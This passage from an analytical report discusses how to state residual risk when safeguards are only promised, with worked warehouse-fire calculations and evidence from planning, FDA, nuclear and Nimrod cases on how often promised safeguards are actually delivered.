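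The probability of failure on demand applies only to an installed trip. An analyst who also wants to include the chance that the owner never buys one needs a further calculation. For the plant as it stands today, she should assign the missing trip a probability of failure of 1, which leaves the expected frequency at one spill every ten years. She can show the figure of one spill every thousand years separately, as the result the owner hopes to achieve.

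*Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (2010) describes a similar use of the method, which is to find out how much more risk reduction a scenario needs. If the company tolerates one spill in a thousand years, the calculation shows that the plant must make spills a hundred times less frequent. That result justifies buying the trip, but it doesn't justify operating the tank as though the trip were already installed.

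### Medical devices: first fitted, then tested

ISO 14971:2019, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines residual risk as the risk remaining after the manufacturer has implemented its safeguards, so a safeguard that is only planned cannot reduce it.

Consider a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's vein. An air bubble in the tube could be dangerous, so the manufacturer decides to add a sensor that stops the pump when it detects air. The manufacturer then has to:

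1. Verify that the safeguard is there, for instance by checking that the pumps leaving the factory contain the sensor and the right software.
2. Verify that it is effective, for instance by injecting bubbles of different sizes and checking that the pump stops.
3. Judge the residual risk against criteria the manufacturer set in its risk management plan.
4. Consider further safeguards if the risk is still unacceptable. If no more are practicable, the manufacturer may weigh the risk against the medical benefit.

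The manufacturer must also check whether the safeguard creates new dangers. For example, an air sensor falsely triggered by a harmless droplet could interrupt a drug the patient needs. Once the manufacturer has dealt with each hazard, it evaluates the device's overall residual risk, and it reviews its risk management before selling the device.

The first two steps match the American conservation agencies' separate tests of implementation and effectiveness.

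The order suits a product because the manufacturer can usually keep it off the market until the tests are complete. But patients in a clinical trial may use the pump before then. If the trial version has no sensor, the manufacturer needs to judge that version's risk separately, much like the Pentagon's event risk. Tests before sale also cover only some of what happens in hospitals, so the standard requires the manufacturer to collect information after release and reconsider the risk if necessary.

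### Changes a regulator approves in advance

A manufacturer of AI software may want to improve it repeatedly after release. If each significant change needed new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), improvements could take a long time to reach patients. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". Two years later the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for devices that use AI.

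Under the guidance, the manufacturer's plan should describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks, including their combined effect. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

For software that detects bleeding in brain scans, a plan could work like this (the figures are invented):

| Later event | What the plan allows |
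|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains the software on scans from a new scanner, and it still finds at least 95 percent of bleeds without more false alarms | Release under the plan |
| The retrained software finds only 91 percent | No release, because it failed the agreed test |
| The manufacturer wants to skip the test because the change seems small | No release under the plan |
| The manufacturer wants the software to detect tumours too | A new application, because this changes what the device is for |

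The plan commits the manufacturer to limits it cannot loosen on its own. The manufacturer can choose when to retrain the software, but a change that exceeds the limits generally needs a new submission to the FDA. A performance standard for silt divides control in the same way.

However, the plan permits the manufacturer to make a change but does not require it. If the manufacturer runs out of money or decides that retraining isn't worthwhile, hospitals would continue to use the old version. Congress dealt with this by allowing the FDA to authorise a plan only if the device remains safe and effective without any of the changes. If the first version missed too many bleeds in older patients, a plan to retrain it later could not make it acceptable.

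One weakness of advance approval is that the manufacturer and the FDA must choose the tests before they know how the software will change. A retrained version might find more bleeds overall but fewer in patients with a rare condition that the test set barely covers. Narrow limits reduce this danger but send more changes back to the FDA.

### Hold points in British nuclear regulation

A nuclear power station takes years to build, and its designers cannot finish the safety case at the start. They may not have chosen a pump supplier yet, and they cannot test the complete cooling system until it is built. British practice is to develop the safety case in stages, typically with separate reports before construction, before commissioning and before operation.

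Each report can rely on future work if something prevents the project from reaching the danger before that work is done. Engineers use a hold point for this, a stage that nobody may pass until a named person or body has agreed that the required work is complete. The legal basis is the site licence. Its standard conditions on construction and commissioning require the licensee to divide the work into stages where appropriate, and let the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) specify stages that cannot begin without its consent.

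Suppose a company assumes in its pre-construction safety report that an emergency pump will start within ten seconds, but no one has tested the pump at full pressure. ONR could allow the company to construct the building but require a successful test before fuel enters the reactor. During construction, the pump would not count as a safeguard, but the reactor would not need it because without fuel there is no chain reaction to control and no used fuel to cool.

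ONR used a similar arrangement for the UK EPR, the reactor design that EDF and Areva proposed for Britain. In December 2011 it gave the design interim acceptance but listed 31 unresolved issues. It would not permit construction of the parts of the station important to nuclear safety until the designers had resolved them. The designers did so, and ONR issued its final acceptance in December 2012. It left other findings for the company that would build and run the station to address at later stages.

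An American licence condition can serve the same purpose if it forbids operation until the work is done, like a permit that keeps drums out of the warehouse until then.

A hold point should come while the project still has alternatives, in this case before the company pours concrete around the pump. If the pump fails its test after that, replacing it with a larger one may cost millions and delay the station by a year. The company will then have a strong reason to argue that twelve seconds is good enough, and the regulator will be under pressure to agree. The Pentagon's senior managers faced a similar problem when they had to decide on residual risk at fielding.

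The value of a hold point also depends on who can release it. Companies set many hold points in their own procedures, and an internal safety committee may enforce them strictly. But if the company can move a hold point to a later stage, the safeguard it requires is only promised.

### The diamond in a safety case diagram

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram so that readers can see which evidence supports which claim. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation, one of the best-known methods, in the 1990s. A rectangle contains a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram contains a strategy for dividing a claim into smaller ones, and a circle refers to evidence, such as a test report. Arrows run from each claim to the claims or evidence that support it.

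A small hollow diamond beneath a claim or strategy marks it as undeveloped, meaning that the author has not yet supplied the argument below it. For the warehouse, part of a diagram might contain these claims:

| Claim | What lies beneath it |
|---|---|
| 1. The store poses an acceptable risk to the neighbours | Claims 2 and 3 |
| 2. Working sprinklers would confine a fire to a small area | Evidence from trials in similar stores |
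| 3. The store has working sprinklers | A diamond |

Claim 1 depends on claims 2 and 3. The trials support claim 2, but the diamond shows that the author has not supported claim 3, so she has not established claim 1. The missing support would matter less if the diagram contained another complete argument for claim 1, such as one showing that the drums now hold only water.

The notation puts a diamond where the argument stops but leaves the claims above it unmarked. In a diagram of several hundred boxes, a reader may see an unqualified conclusion on the first page and the diamond only on the thirtieth. Readers of a prose summary are even more likely to miss the diamond, because the summary will probably include the top claim and omit the mark.

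The author can also remove the diamond without finishing the sprinklers. She could put a circle under claim 3 that refers to the "sprinkler installation plan", which would make the branch appear to end in evidence, though a plan shows only intent. Or she could turn claim 3 into an assumption, shown as an oval marked with an A. An assumption needs no evidence beneath it, so the missing sprinklers would look like normal background.

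A reviewer therefore has to read the plans and assumptions as well as search for diamonds. A diamond does not prove that a safeguard is missing, because the sprinklers may be working while the author waits for the engineer's report. The diagram shows the state of the argument, so the reviewer has to ask about the building separately.

If the sprinklers are missing, the author should change claim 1 to match what she can support. "The store would pose an acceptable risk with working sprinklers" is accurate, but it does not justify storing drums there now. If the planning authority has prohibited drums until the sprinklers pass their test, she can make the firmer claim that the empty store poses an acceptable risk to the neighbours and that no drums may enter before the sprinklers pass. The planning condition and an inspection showing that the building is empty would support that claim. The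 diamond would move to a separate claim about the store in use, which she can complete after the test.

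## What residual risk should be stated if a safeguard is missing or fails?

If an assessor rewords a claim to read "acceptable with working sprinklers", readers know that the claim has a condition. They still don't know how dangerous the store is if nobody meets that condition. To tell them, she needs to state at least four figures for the risk:

1. with no safeguards
2. with only the safeguards in place
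3. with the committed safeguards working as well
4. with every promised and proposed safeguard working as well

The second figure describes the site today, while the third and fourth are forecasts. An owner seeking approval will usually prefer to quote the fourth. If the fourth is much lower than the third, most of the improvement depends on work that nobody is required to do.

### Reports that give the "without" figure

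In Ireland, the EPA's *Guidelines on the information to be contained in Environmental Impact Assessment Reports* (2022) define a worst-case effect as the effect a project would have if its mitigation substantially failed. Both the people who write environmental reports and the authorities that judge those reports are supposed to take these statutory guidelines into account.

Under the Irish definition, the "worst case" is the same project in the same place, with mitigation that "substantially" fails. This is more modest than the long chain of unlikely events that the term often suggests. The assessor should already have most of the information, because she had to estimate the harm before deciding that it needed mitigation. The word "substantially" leaves her some choice, so if a warehouse has several safeguards, she should state which of them she assumed would fail.

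The figure can be stated in a sentence. Hoare's *Reporting mitigation in environmental statements* suggests that a British report could describe the noise from a project with a barrier in place, then add that levels would probably be 10 decibels higher without it, which would be a significant effect. People generally hear an extra 10 decibels as about twice as loud, so residents can tell how much louder the project would be if the developer left the barrier out. Hoare offers this wording as a way to show that a barrier is effective, so a developer can include it without seeming to doubt its own plans.

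Whether a report includes the "without" figure may depend on how the safeguard is classified. Hoare describes a survey in which British practitioners sorted common measures into "embedded mitigation" and other mitigation, and split evenly on noise barriers. IEMA does not ask for the "without" figure when a measure is part of the design, so two consultants could assess the same barrier and only one of them would mention the 10 decibels.

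Some of the practitioners thought that separating embedded mitigation was useful because it kept unrealistic and unlikely effects out of the report. This is reasonable, since nobody intends to build the project without its barrier and these reports are already long. But calling an effect unlikely is a judgement about what the developer will do, and readers cannot check that judgement if the report leaves the effect out.

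The risk with no safeguards is also hard to estimate in practice, because it is not obvious how much to remove. An assessor of a warehouse, for example, can leave out the sprinklers, but if she leaves out the walls she is no longer assessing a warehouse. She should list the safeguards she has removed and assume that everything else stays in place.

IEMA asks authors to check whether they have judged an effect both before and after mitigation, where relevant, and to consider uncertainty about who is responsible, how the authority will secure compliance and how likely the measure is to achieve its aim. This is good advice, but "before" and "after" match only the first and fourth figures. If a site has one working safeguard and three planned ones, neither figure describes the risk its neighbours face today.

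The figure for risk without a safeguard can also show the effect of a design change. *DARC* (2026) is a draft environmental statement for a military radar site at Cawdor Barracks in Wales, where the designers may still move equipment short distances. According to the draft, such moves could increase the number of places where operational noise would be significant without mitigation. A reader who saw only the result with mitigation would not learn that the site might depend more on mitigation after the change.

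The draft predicts that construction noise will have no significant effects after measures including acoustic barriers, careful scheduling and community engagement. Community engagement may make the noise easier to live with, but it doesn't lower the sound level. Separate figures for each measure would show how much of the reduction comes from the barriers.

### A worked example

Suppose that, with no safeguards, a fire in the warehouse would send toxic smoke over the houses 0.01 times a year, or once a century on average. Safeguard A is a fire crew with hoses, which is in place and fails to stop one such fire in ten. Safeguard B is the sprinkler system, which nobody has undertaken to install. Its designers expect it to fail one time in ten as well. The authority will tolerate no more than 0.0005 accidents a year, or one in 2,000 years. (These figures, like the others in the example, are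 invented.)

If the two safeguards fail independently, the calculation is:

accidents a year = rate with no safeguards × chance that A fails × chance that B fails

| Safeguards counted | Calculation | Accidents a year | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 20 times the limit |
| In place (A) | 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.001 | Twice the limit |
| In place and committed (still only A) | 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.001 | Twice the limit |
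| Every proposal added (A and B) | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0001 | One-fifth of the limit |

The author should keep the third row even though it repeats the second, because the repetition shows that nobody is bound to make the store any safer than it is now.

B's failure rate of one in ten is only a specification, but the assessor can test how a higher rate would affect the result. If the installed sprinklers failed three times in ten, the last figure would be 0.0003, which is still within the limit. The store would exceed the limit only if they failed more than half the time. This decision therefore depends much more on whether the owner installs the sprinklers than on whether they meet the specified failure rate.

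She should also work out the rate if the store loses a safeguard it already has. If the owner disbands the fire crew, the rate returns to 0.01, which is 20 times the limit. If the owner installs sprinklers and then disbands the crew to save money, the rate is 0.001, the same as before the sprinklers. The rate is 0.0001 only if the owner keeps the crew after installing the sprinklers.

All these figures describe how often the accident happens, but a reader also needs to know how bad it would be. The report should describe the fire that neither the crew nor the sprinklers stop, including how far the smoke would travel and how many people live in its path. If a safeguard makes harm less severe but not less frequent, as a noise barrier does, the assessor should compare the harm with and without the safeguard, as Hoare does in decibels.

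### Why the average is not enough

Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner will install the sprinklers. She can combine the two possible outcomes into one expected rate:

(chance that B is built × rate with B) + (chance that it isn't × rate without B)

0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046

The warehouse's rate will be 0.0001 with sprinklers and 0.001 without them, which is twice the limit of 0.0005. It appears to pass only because 0.00046, a rate it will never have, is below the limit.

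The average, 0.00046, is the right rate for betting on whether there will be an accident next year if the owner has not yet decided. It would also suit an insurer that covers 100 such warehouses. About 60 of them would get sprinklers, and the insurer could expect roughly 0.046 accidents a year across the group. However, the people living beside the other 40 would still face twice the limit, which is meant to protect the neighbours of each warehouse.

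The average also combines two different kinds of uncertainty. A valve sticks by chance, but the owner chooses whether to buy sprinklers, and the authority's decision can influence that choice. Once the authority has approved the store because of a 60% chance of sprinklers, the owner has less reason to buy them, so the 60% estimate may become too high.

The result is also sensitive to small changes in the estimated chance of sprinklers. The average meets the limit if that chance is at least about 56%. At 55%, the average is 0.000505 and the store fails. Few assessors could tell a 60% chance that an owner will keep its word from a 55% chance, yet here that difference would decide whether the store is approved.

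The assessor can still report the average if she gives the figures with and without B beside it. The authority should judge the store on the figure without B, unless something prevents the owner from storing drums before B works. Similarly, the withdrawn American guidance on mitigation funding required an agency that foresaw a shortage of money to assess the effects without the measure.

### A safeguard that arrives late

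Now suppose that the owner is certain to install the sprinklers, but only halfway through a three-year permit. The rate is 0.001 for the first 18 months and 0.0001 for the next 18:

(1.5 × 0.001 + 1.5 × 0.0001) ÷ 3 = 0.00055

The store exceeds the limit on average even though the owner keeps its promise. If the sprinklers also have only a 60% chance of arriving, the expected rate rises to 0.00073.

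An average over time depends on the period the assessor chooses. Over a ten-year permit with the same 18-month wait, the average would be 0.000235, less than half the limit. The owner could therefore pass by asking for a longer permit, without installing the sprinklers any sooner or reducing the danger to the neighbours during the wait.

The assessor can avoid this problem by giving a separate rate for each stage, much as the Pentagon's event risk describes a truck as it is on the day of the test. For the warehouse, she would report 0.001 until the sprinklers pass their test and 0.0001 afterwards. She can also report that each month without sprinklers adds 0.000075 to the expected number of accidents, so that an authority can weigh the added risk of a six-month extension against whatever the owner offers in return, such as keeping fewer drums.

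### When one fault disables both safeguards

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 assumes that the fire crew and the sprinklers fail for unrelated reasons. But the crew's hoses and the sprinklers would take their water from the same main. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the main is out of action when a fire starts, in which case both safeguards fail. In the other 99% of fires they fail independently, as before. The chance that both fail is then:

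0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0199

Multiplied by 0.01 fires a year, this gives 0.000199 accidents, or about 0.0002. The failure of the main is ten times rarer than the other failures of either safeguard, yet it doubles the accident rate. (The calculation adds the failed main to each safeguard's own failures. If the original one in ten already includes it, the result is about 0.00018.)

If the sprinklers failed one time in 100 instead of one in ten, the accident rate would fall to about 0.00011, but no further improvement to the sprinklers or the crew could bring it below 0.0001 while both rely on the water main. The owner could get about the same reduction by giving the ordinary sprinklers their own water tank. Any later improvement to the sprinklers would then have its full effect.

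Proposed safeguards can also depend on the same funding. Suppose the owner also proposes a fire-resistant wall, with the same failure rate as the sprinklers and the same 60% chance of being built, and that the two safeguards fail independently. If the owner decides on each separately, the expected rate is about 0.00021. If both depend on one bank loan, so that the owner builds both or neither, the expected rate is about 0.00041. One refused loan could cancel every proposal that depends on it, so a long list of proposals can be less reassuring than it looks.

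### When nobody knows whether the safeguard will arrive

An assessor rarely has good grounds for a figure such as 60%. She may have little more than a letter from the owner that describes the sprinklers as "planned".

She could report both bounds, a rate of 0.0001 if the sprinklers are installed and 0.001 if they aren't, without guessing which is more likely. But the limit lies between the two figures, so the authority still has to decide what to do. A busy official may simply take the midpoint of 0.00055, which assumes a 50% chance of sprinklers. The assessor can help by adding the break-even figure of 56%, since it is easier to judge whether the chance of installation is clearly above or below that than to come up with a percentage. This only helps, though, if the official has a good reason to use the average.

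Past follow-through is usually better evidence than the owner's letter, as long as the record shows whether promised measures were carried out. IEMA cites a study of English planning applications (Tinker et al., 2005) in which about half the mitigation measures proposed in environmental statements did not become planning conditions or obligations. The assessor should not enter this as a 50% chance that the sprinklers will be built, because developers sometimes carry out measures that are not required and neglect some that are.

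The owner's record may be more relevant, but it is often short. Suppose the owner has kept three of its last five promises to install safety equipment. The rate is 60%, but with so few cases a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. The expected accident rate could be anywhere from about 0.00015 to 0.00087, which is hardly narrower than the bounds. The assessor also has to check how the owner counted. A system installed two years late should not count as a promise kept if people were exposed to the danger in the meantime.

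Giving no credit is simple and hard for the owner to manipulate. The assessor reports 0.001, which is correct for the store today whatever the owner intends. But an owner with sprinklers on order gets the same figure as one who has never considered them, so a strict authority might reject a project whose safeguards would almost certainly have arrived on time. The fourth figure reduces this problem because it still reflects the plan, and the authority can approve the store on condition that the sprinklers pass a test before any drums arrive.

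Giving no credit for promised safeguards is the best basis for deciding whether an existing hazard can continue. The bounds are still worth reporting, because they show the neighbours how much depends on the promise. Follow-through rates are more useful for planning across many sites, such as deciding how many inspectors an authority will need.

### Owners who rate their own promises

The owner knows more than anyone else about whether it will install the sprinklers, but it also gains the most from a high estimate. If 56% is enough for approval, the owner has a reason to say 60%. Even a sincere estimate may be too high, because people who plan projects commonly underestimate how long the work will take and how much will go wrong.

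The assessor should therefore ask the owner for facts and make the estimate herself. A signed contract, a paid deposit and a delivery date are better evidence than the owner's claim to be "90% confident". She can also ask whether the owner would accept a permit condition that the store be emptied if the sprinklers are not working by the promised date. An owner who is almost certain to meet the date risks little by agreeing. A refusal is a reason to lower the estimate, though it doesn't prove bad faith, because the water company might cause a delay.

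An assessor paid by the owner may also be biased. For a later stage, IEMA recommends that an independent clerk of works check whether the developer is complying with its mitigation. The developer pays for the clerk, but the planning authority appoints the clerk, who reports directly to the authority and the regulators. An authority could appoint someone in the same way to estimate, before approval, how likely the promised safeguards are to be put in place. This would cost money and take time, so it makes most sense when the estimated risk without the safeguard is over the limit.

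### A sample register entry

The registers that English highways projects use need not state the risk without each safeguard. An entry for the warehouse sprinklers could add it like this, supposing that keeping pesticide out of the building would lower the accident rate to 0.0004 with only the fire crew:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | Sprinklers above every rack |
| Status | Proposed |
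| Owner | Nobody yet; the warehouse company's operations director will decide by 31 March whether to install them |
| Evidence | Trials in similar stores show that sprinklers confine such fires; no contract, budget or permit condition shows that this store will get them |
| Date | No installation date |
| Risk without it | 0.001 accidents a year, twice the limit; toxic smoke would reach the houses |
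| Risk with it | 0.0002 accidents a year if the sprinklers share the fire crew's water main (forecast) |
| Fallback | The company keeps all pesticide at another site from today, which lowers the rate to 0.0004 |
| Event that stops operation | The fire crew is off duty or the water main is shut for more than an hour. The company stops deliveries, hires a fire engine that carries its own water, and empties the store within three days |

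The fallback starts immediately because the store is over the limit without sprinklers. If the company waited until 31 March to see whether the director approved them, the neighbours would face twice the tolerable risk until then. Someone also has to check that the pesticide has been removed.

Authors should state the fallback, even if they would prefer to leave it out because it admits that the safeguard might fail, and they should make sure that the rest of the report agrees with it. IEMA describes a case in which North Norfolk Council decided that, with mitigation, a development posed no risk of significant effects on a protected watercourse. The council also required the developer to monitor the water and act to improve it if its quality declined. The monitoring requirement was sensible, but the court ruled that it was inconsistent with the council's finding of no risk.

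If a permit later requires the sprinklers, the status, owner, evidence and date will change, but the risk without them will still be 0.001. That figure should stay in the register even after installation, because the company may shut the system down for repairs and will need to know what risk it is taking.

The evidence should include how the safeguard performs in use. Under the Government of Canada's *Guidance for Proponents*, developers run follow-up programmes to check whether an assessment's predictions were accurate and whether the mitigation worked and, if it didn't, why. Monitoring may end once a developer has shown that a measure is effective. That could be reasonable for a completed earth bank that blocks noise, but a sprinkler pump can seize up years after passing its first test, so its entry needs a date for the next test.

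The stopping event must lead to an action that ends the danger. Closing the warehouse to deliveries would leave the drums inside, where they could still burn, so the company has to remove them. It also needs the hired fire engine during the removal, since moving hundreds of drums of solvent could start a fire.

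## How often are promised safeguards carried out?

A safeguard proposed in an assessment may be left out of the permit, required by the permit but missing from the finished project, or lost years after installation. Researchers have measured losses at each stage, though in different places and mostly for environmental measures. An assessor who uses one of their rates needs to know which losses it includes.

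### From the report to the permit

Tinker, Cobb and colleagues (2005), in *Impact mitigation in environmental impact assessment*, compared the mitigation measures developers proposed with those planning authorities then required. They listed every measure in the environmental statements for 40 approved projects, dating from 1988 to mid-2003, in four counties in the east of England. They then looked for each measure in the planning conditions and section 106 agreements.

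| What happened to the measure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It became a planning condition | 686 | 42% |
| It became an obligation in a section 106 agreement | 133 | 8% |
| Neither | 831 | 50% |

Developers could choose whether to carry out most of the 831 measures in the last row. Some of these measures had probably become irrelevant because the design had changed. Others may have been covered by another regulator, since planners were advised in government guidance not to duplicate pollution controls. Vague wording also made measures harder to turn into conditions.

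The share left out varied by subject. Authorities left out 28% of the measures for landscape but 60% of those for noise.

They also added 638 conditions and 92 obligations that the statements had not mentioned. Neighbours may therefore have ended up with as much protection as the statements described, but through different measures. Some of the additions may not have been real concessions. Tinker and colleagues report a suggestion that cynical developers hold measures back so that they can appear to concede them later.

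Longer lists of mitigation measures did not lead to more conditions. For quarries and waste sites, which made up 25 of the 40 projects, each statement led to about 17 conditions on average, both before and after 1998. The average number of measures that authorities left out rose from 11 per statement to about 21. Only seven of these statements date from before 1998, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to judge a report by how many safeguards it lists.

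The study has two larger limits. It weighted every measure equally, even though the missing half may have been more or less important than the rest. Nobody visited the sites, so the study cannot show how many measures of either kind the developers carried out.

### From the permit to the ground

Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite surveyed 42 new housing estates for *Lost Nature* (2024). The estates had 5,935 houses in total and were in five English planning authorities, which had first given permission between 2012 and 2020. All the estates, or at least the phases surveyed, were complete. Between June and August 2024, the surveyors walked every street with the approved plans and checked for the trees, ponds, bat boxes and other features that planning conditions required. At 38 of the estates, two people did the checking.

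On average, 53% of the required features were there. Without trees, the figure fell to 34%.

| Feature | Required | Found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponds | 36 | 25.5 | 71% |
| Trees | 4,654 | 2,820 | 61% |
| Sections of native hedge | 126 | 66 | 52% |
| Areas of wildflower grassland | 194 | 79 | 41% |
| Bird boxes | 447 | 114 | 26% |
| Bat boxes | 421 | 107 | 25% |
| Hedgehog highways (gaps in fences) | 12 | 2 | 17% |
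| Insect boxes | 12 | 0 | 0% |

(The surveyors sometimes gave half marks, for instance to a tree in poor health.)

These features were legally binding and met most of the criteria for a committed safeguard, but about half were missing. An assessor who gave full credit to every feature in the permits would have counted about twice as many as residents received.

Enforcement was the weak point, because a legal power to punish breaches has little effect if nobody looks for them. According to Chapman and colleagues, most enforcement teams only have the resources to respond to public complaints, and few of their staff are trained to recognise a wildflower seed mix or a bat box built into a wall.

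The headline figures depend heavily on what the surveyors counted. Trees make up about three-quarters of the items, so the 53% mostly reflects trees. Bird and bat boxes make up more than half of the remainder. Excluding trees and boxes, about 44% of features were present. None of these figures measures the loss to wildlife, because a bat box counts as much as a pond. One estate scored zero because it lacked three bat boxes, the only features counted there. The boxes were supposed to replace a roost that the developer had demolished.

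The sample was not random either. The surveyors chose authorities that published the necessary documents, and estates that had ecological features to check. Large national builders had built 57% of the estates, compared with about 40% of new homes nationally. A few counts differ between the report's tables and its text. For example, the number of winter shelters for reptiles and amphibians is nine in one and six in the other. Wild Justice, a wildlife campaign group, commissioned the work. Chapman and Tait acknowledged in *Property developers installing as few as half of promised ecological features* that it had not yet been peer reviewed.

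None of this makes a rate near 100% plausible. The method is simple enough for builders to repeat on their own estates, and they could photograph any bat boxes they had installed. The industry's published complaints are instead about biodiversity net gain, a rule that since 2024 has required most new developments in England to leave biodiversity at least 10% higher than before. The Home Builders Federation's *home building industry calls for reforms to biodiversity net gain* reports a survey of more than 80 companies and argues that the way the rule works puts pressure on housebuilding. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether builders install what their permits require.

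The net gain rule came too late for the 2024 survey to test. Chapman and colleagues expect similar failures under it, because authorities will secure many of the new habitats with the same kind of planning condition. *How to audit a new build housing development* (Chapman and Tait, 2026) now gives residents instructions for checking their own estates. The guide contains no second survey, and it wrongly gives 53% as the share of features missing in the first. If enough residents use the method, their checks may eventually provide a larger sample, although people who suspect a problem are more likely to check.

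### Installed, then lost

Many of the missing trees had been planted but died. On one estate in the north of England, the surveyors saw many new trees that seemed healthy in April and were dead by August. A survey in April would have recorded a much higher rate of follow-through there. Most maintenance plans required someone to replace dead trees during the first five years, but on most estates contractors had removed the dead trees without replacing them, or left them standing.

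Maintenance also destroyed some features. Contractors mowed some wildflower meadows every fortnight, like lawns, and on one estate a worker with a strimmer cut down a newly planted hedge. The surveyors often could not tell whether a developer had failed to sow a meadow or a contractor had ruined it, so their figures combine the two failures.

The survey measured compliance with the plans, so some features it recorded as present would have done little for wildlife. One developer dug ponds for amphibians but did not fence them off, despite requests from the authority's ecologist, and someone introduced goldfish, which eat young amphibians. Another estate had bird boxes mounted upside down.

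Wetland permits in the United States are an older example of the same problem. Under the Clean Water Act, the Army Corps of Engineers can let developers fill a wetland if they create or restore wetland elsewhere. Between 1993 and 2000, its permits required about 1.8 acres of new or restored wetland for every acre filled, which should have produced a net gain. *Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act* (2001), a US National Research Council report, found that developers never started some of the required projects and that many others fell short of their permits. It concluded that the programme was not achieving its goal of no net loss of wetland functions, such as storing floodwater and supporting wildlife. The Corps's records were too poor to support a reliable national estimate of how often developers met their permit requirements.

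Later research suggests that even completed projects fall short of natural wetlands. *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (Moreno-Mateos et al., 2012) pooled data from 621 wetland sites around the world. Even a century after restoration, measures of plant and animal life were on average 26% lower than in comparable natural wetlands, and measures of processes such as carbon storage were 23% lower. Large wetlands and those in warm climates recovered faster. Many of the sites were unrelated to American permits, so these percentages are not a failure rate for the Corps's programme, but they do mean that restoring an acre should not automatically be counted as making up for the loss of another.

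### A regulator without a list

In 2011, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not systematically track reactor operators' regulatory commitments, which are not legally binding, so it could not have calculated how often operators kept them. The lack of systematic tracking was one of the main findings of the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Licensee Commitments* (2011). The auditors interviewed 54 NRC staff, read 88 reports of earlier checks on operators, and watched three checks in progress.

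Operators kept their own lists of commitments. NRC's copies were scattered through years of correspondence, and the project manager responsible for each plant could not independently produce a complete list. Every three years, project managers had to check a sample of commitments, which they drew from NRC's document archive, from personal lists or partly from the operator's records. About half of the project managers interviewed said they would not physically inspect the work, but all the branch chiefs interviewed thought they should. In one check the auditors watched, the project manager had missed a whole year of commitments and saw no need to add them because the operator did internal audits.

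In 2007, an NRC inspection found that an operator had still not completed a safety-significant commitment it made in 1979. NRC then issued a Notice of Deviation, and by the time of the audit it had issued no more for unfulfilled commitments. Operators may have fulfilled their commitments in those years, or their failures to do so may have gone unnoticed.

Staff disagreed about what a commitment was. Of 30 asked, 27% thought NRC could base a regulatory decision on one, which its rules forbid. Some distinguished "big C" commitments from "small c" ones but gave contradictory definitions. The confusion had practical effects. One operator had committed to run its reactor at a lower power than its licence allowed. Staff said breaking this commitment could have harmed safe operation, and an NRC lawyer later confirmed that the limit should have been a licence amendment.

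NRC rewrote its instructions in September 2012. In *Regulatory Commitment Issues*, Hughey (2012) told operators to expect closer attention to their use of commitments. Project managers received more guidance on choosing a sample and verifying the work, and had to look for "misapplied" commitments, which staff had wrongly relied on for an approval. NRC also created an online course for project managers to take every two years.

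Staff also became more careful about wording. NRC had approved requests from two plants "subject to" the operators analysing any flaws found in an upcoming inspection. Its lawyers and managers considered the analysis a legal obligation, but the operators' letters called it a regulatory commitment. When a third plant, Beaver Valley, made the same request, the project manager wrote that the operator could not change this obligation through its own commitment procedures.

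The new checks found no misapplied commitments in their first nine months, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations* (2013). A later check at the Limerick plant found six misapplied commitments, all connected with a 2011 approval, and the operator had carried out all of them. That is reassuring about Limerick, but six commitments at one plant cannot establish a rate for the industry.

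The inspector general had also recommended a tool for tracking commitments that mattered to safety or to an approval, depending on how many NRC found. NRC decided against a database, citing the Grand Gulf plant, whose operator was tracking about 5,300 items as regulatory commitments, 77 of them still open. Searching thousands of entries at every plant for the few that mattered would have been a lot of work, but an important commitment could also easily get lost among so many trivial ones. NRC agreed to track any misapplied commitment that still needed action after a check, and the inspector general closed the last recommendations in November 2013.

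### "Further work" on the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a hot-air duct. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, was meant to find dangers of this kind.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had done most of the analysis for the safety case. Haddon-Cave found that the company had left about 40% of the hazards "open", with work still to do, and about 30% "unclassified", with no rating of the risk. Some hazards were in both groups, including the fire hazard from the hot-air duct. For many of these hazards, BAE Systems made only a vague recommendation that someone do further work, although the Nimrod was already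 flying.

Three organisations had a chance to stop the safety case:

- BAE Systems presented the task as complete at handover meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave concluded that it had deliberately not told its customer how many hazards remained open or unclassified.
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without having read BAE Systems' reports.
- The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod accepted the work. It later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated the one from the duct "tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong.

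He also found that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the fleet had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to complete. In his view, a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

A single accident cannot show how often safety cases contain unfinished work, and investigators look hardest at the cases that ended in disaster. But the Nimrod accident is evidence that an independent signature means little unless the signatory has read the analysis. Anyone reading the final safety case could have asked how many hazards were still open and who was responsible for each, and the answer would have alarmed even a reader who knew nothing about aircraft.

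### What goes with follow-through

Since nobody has run an experiment, these records can only suggest why some safeguards get carried out and others don't.

Safeguards seem to be carried out more often when the owner has another reason to want them. Trees make an estate easier to sell, and many of the ponds on the English estates were part of the drainage system, but bat boxes serve neither purpose. The surveyors found only 10% of the bird and bat boxes meant for trees, compared with 39% of those meant for the outside walls of houses. The boxes in woodland are harder to see, and ecological consultants often install them after their main work for the developer has finished.

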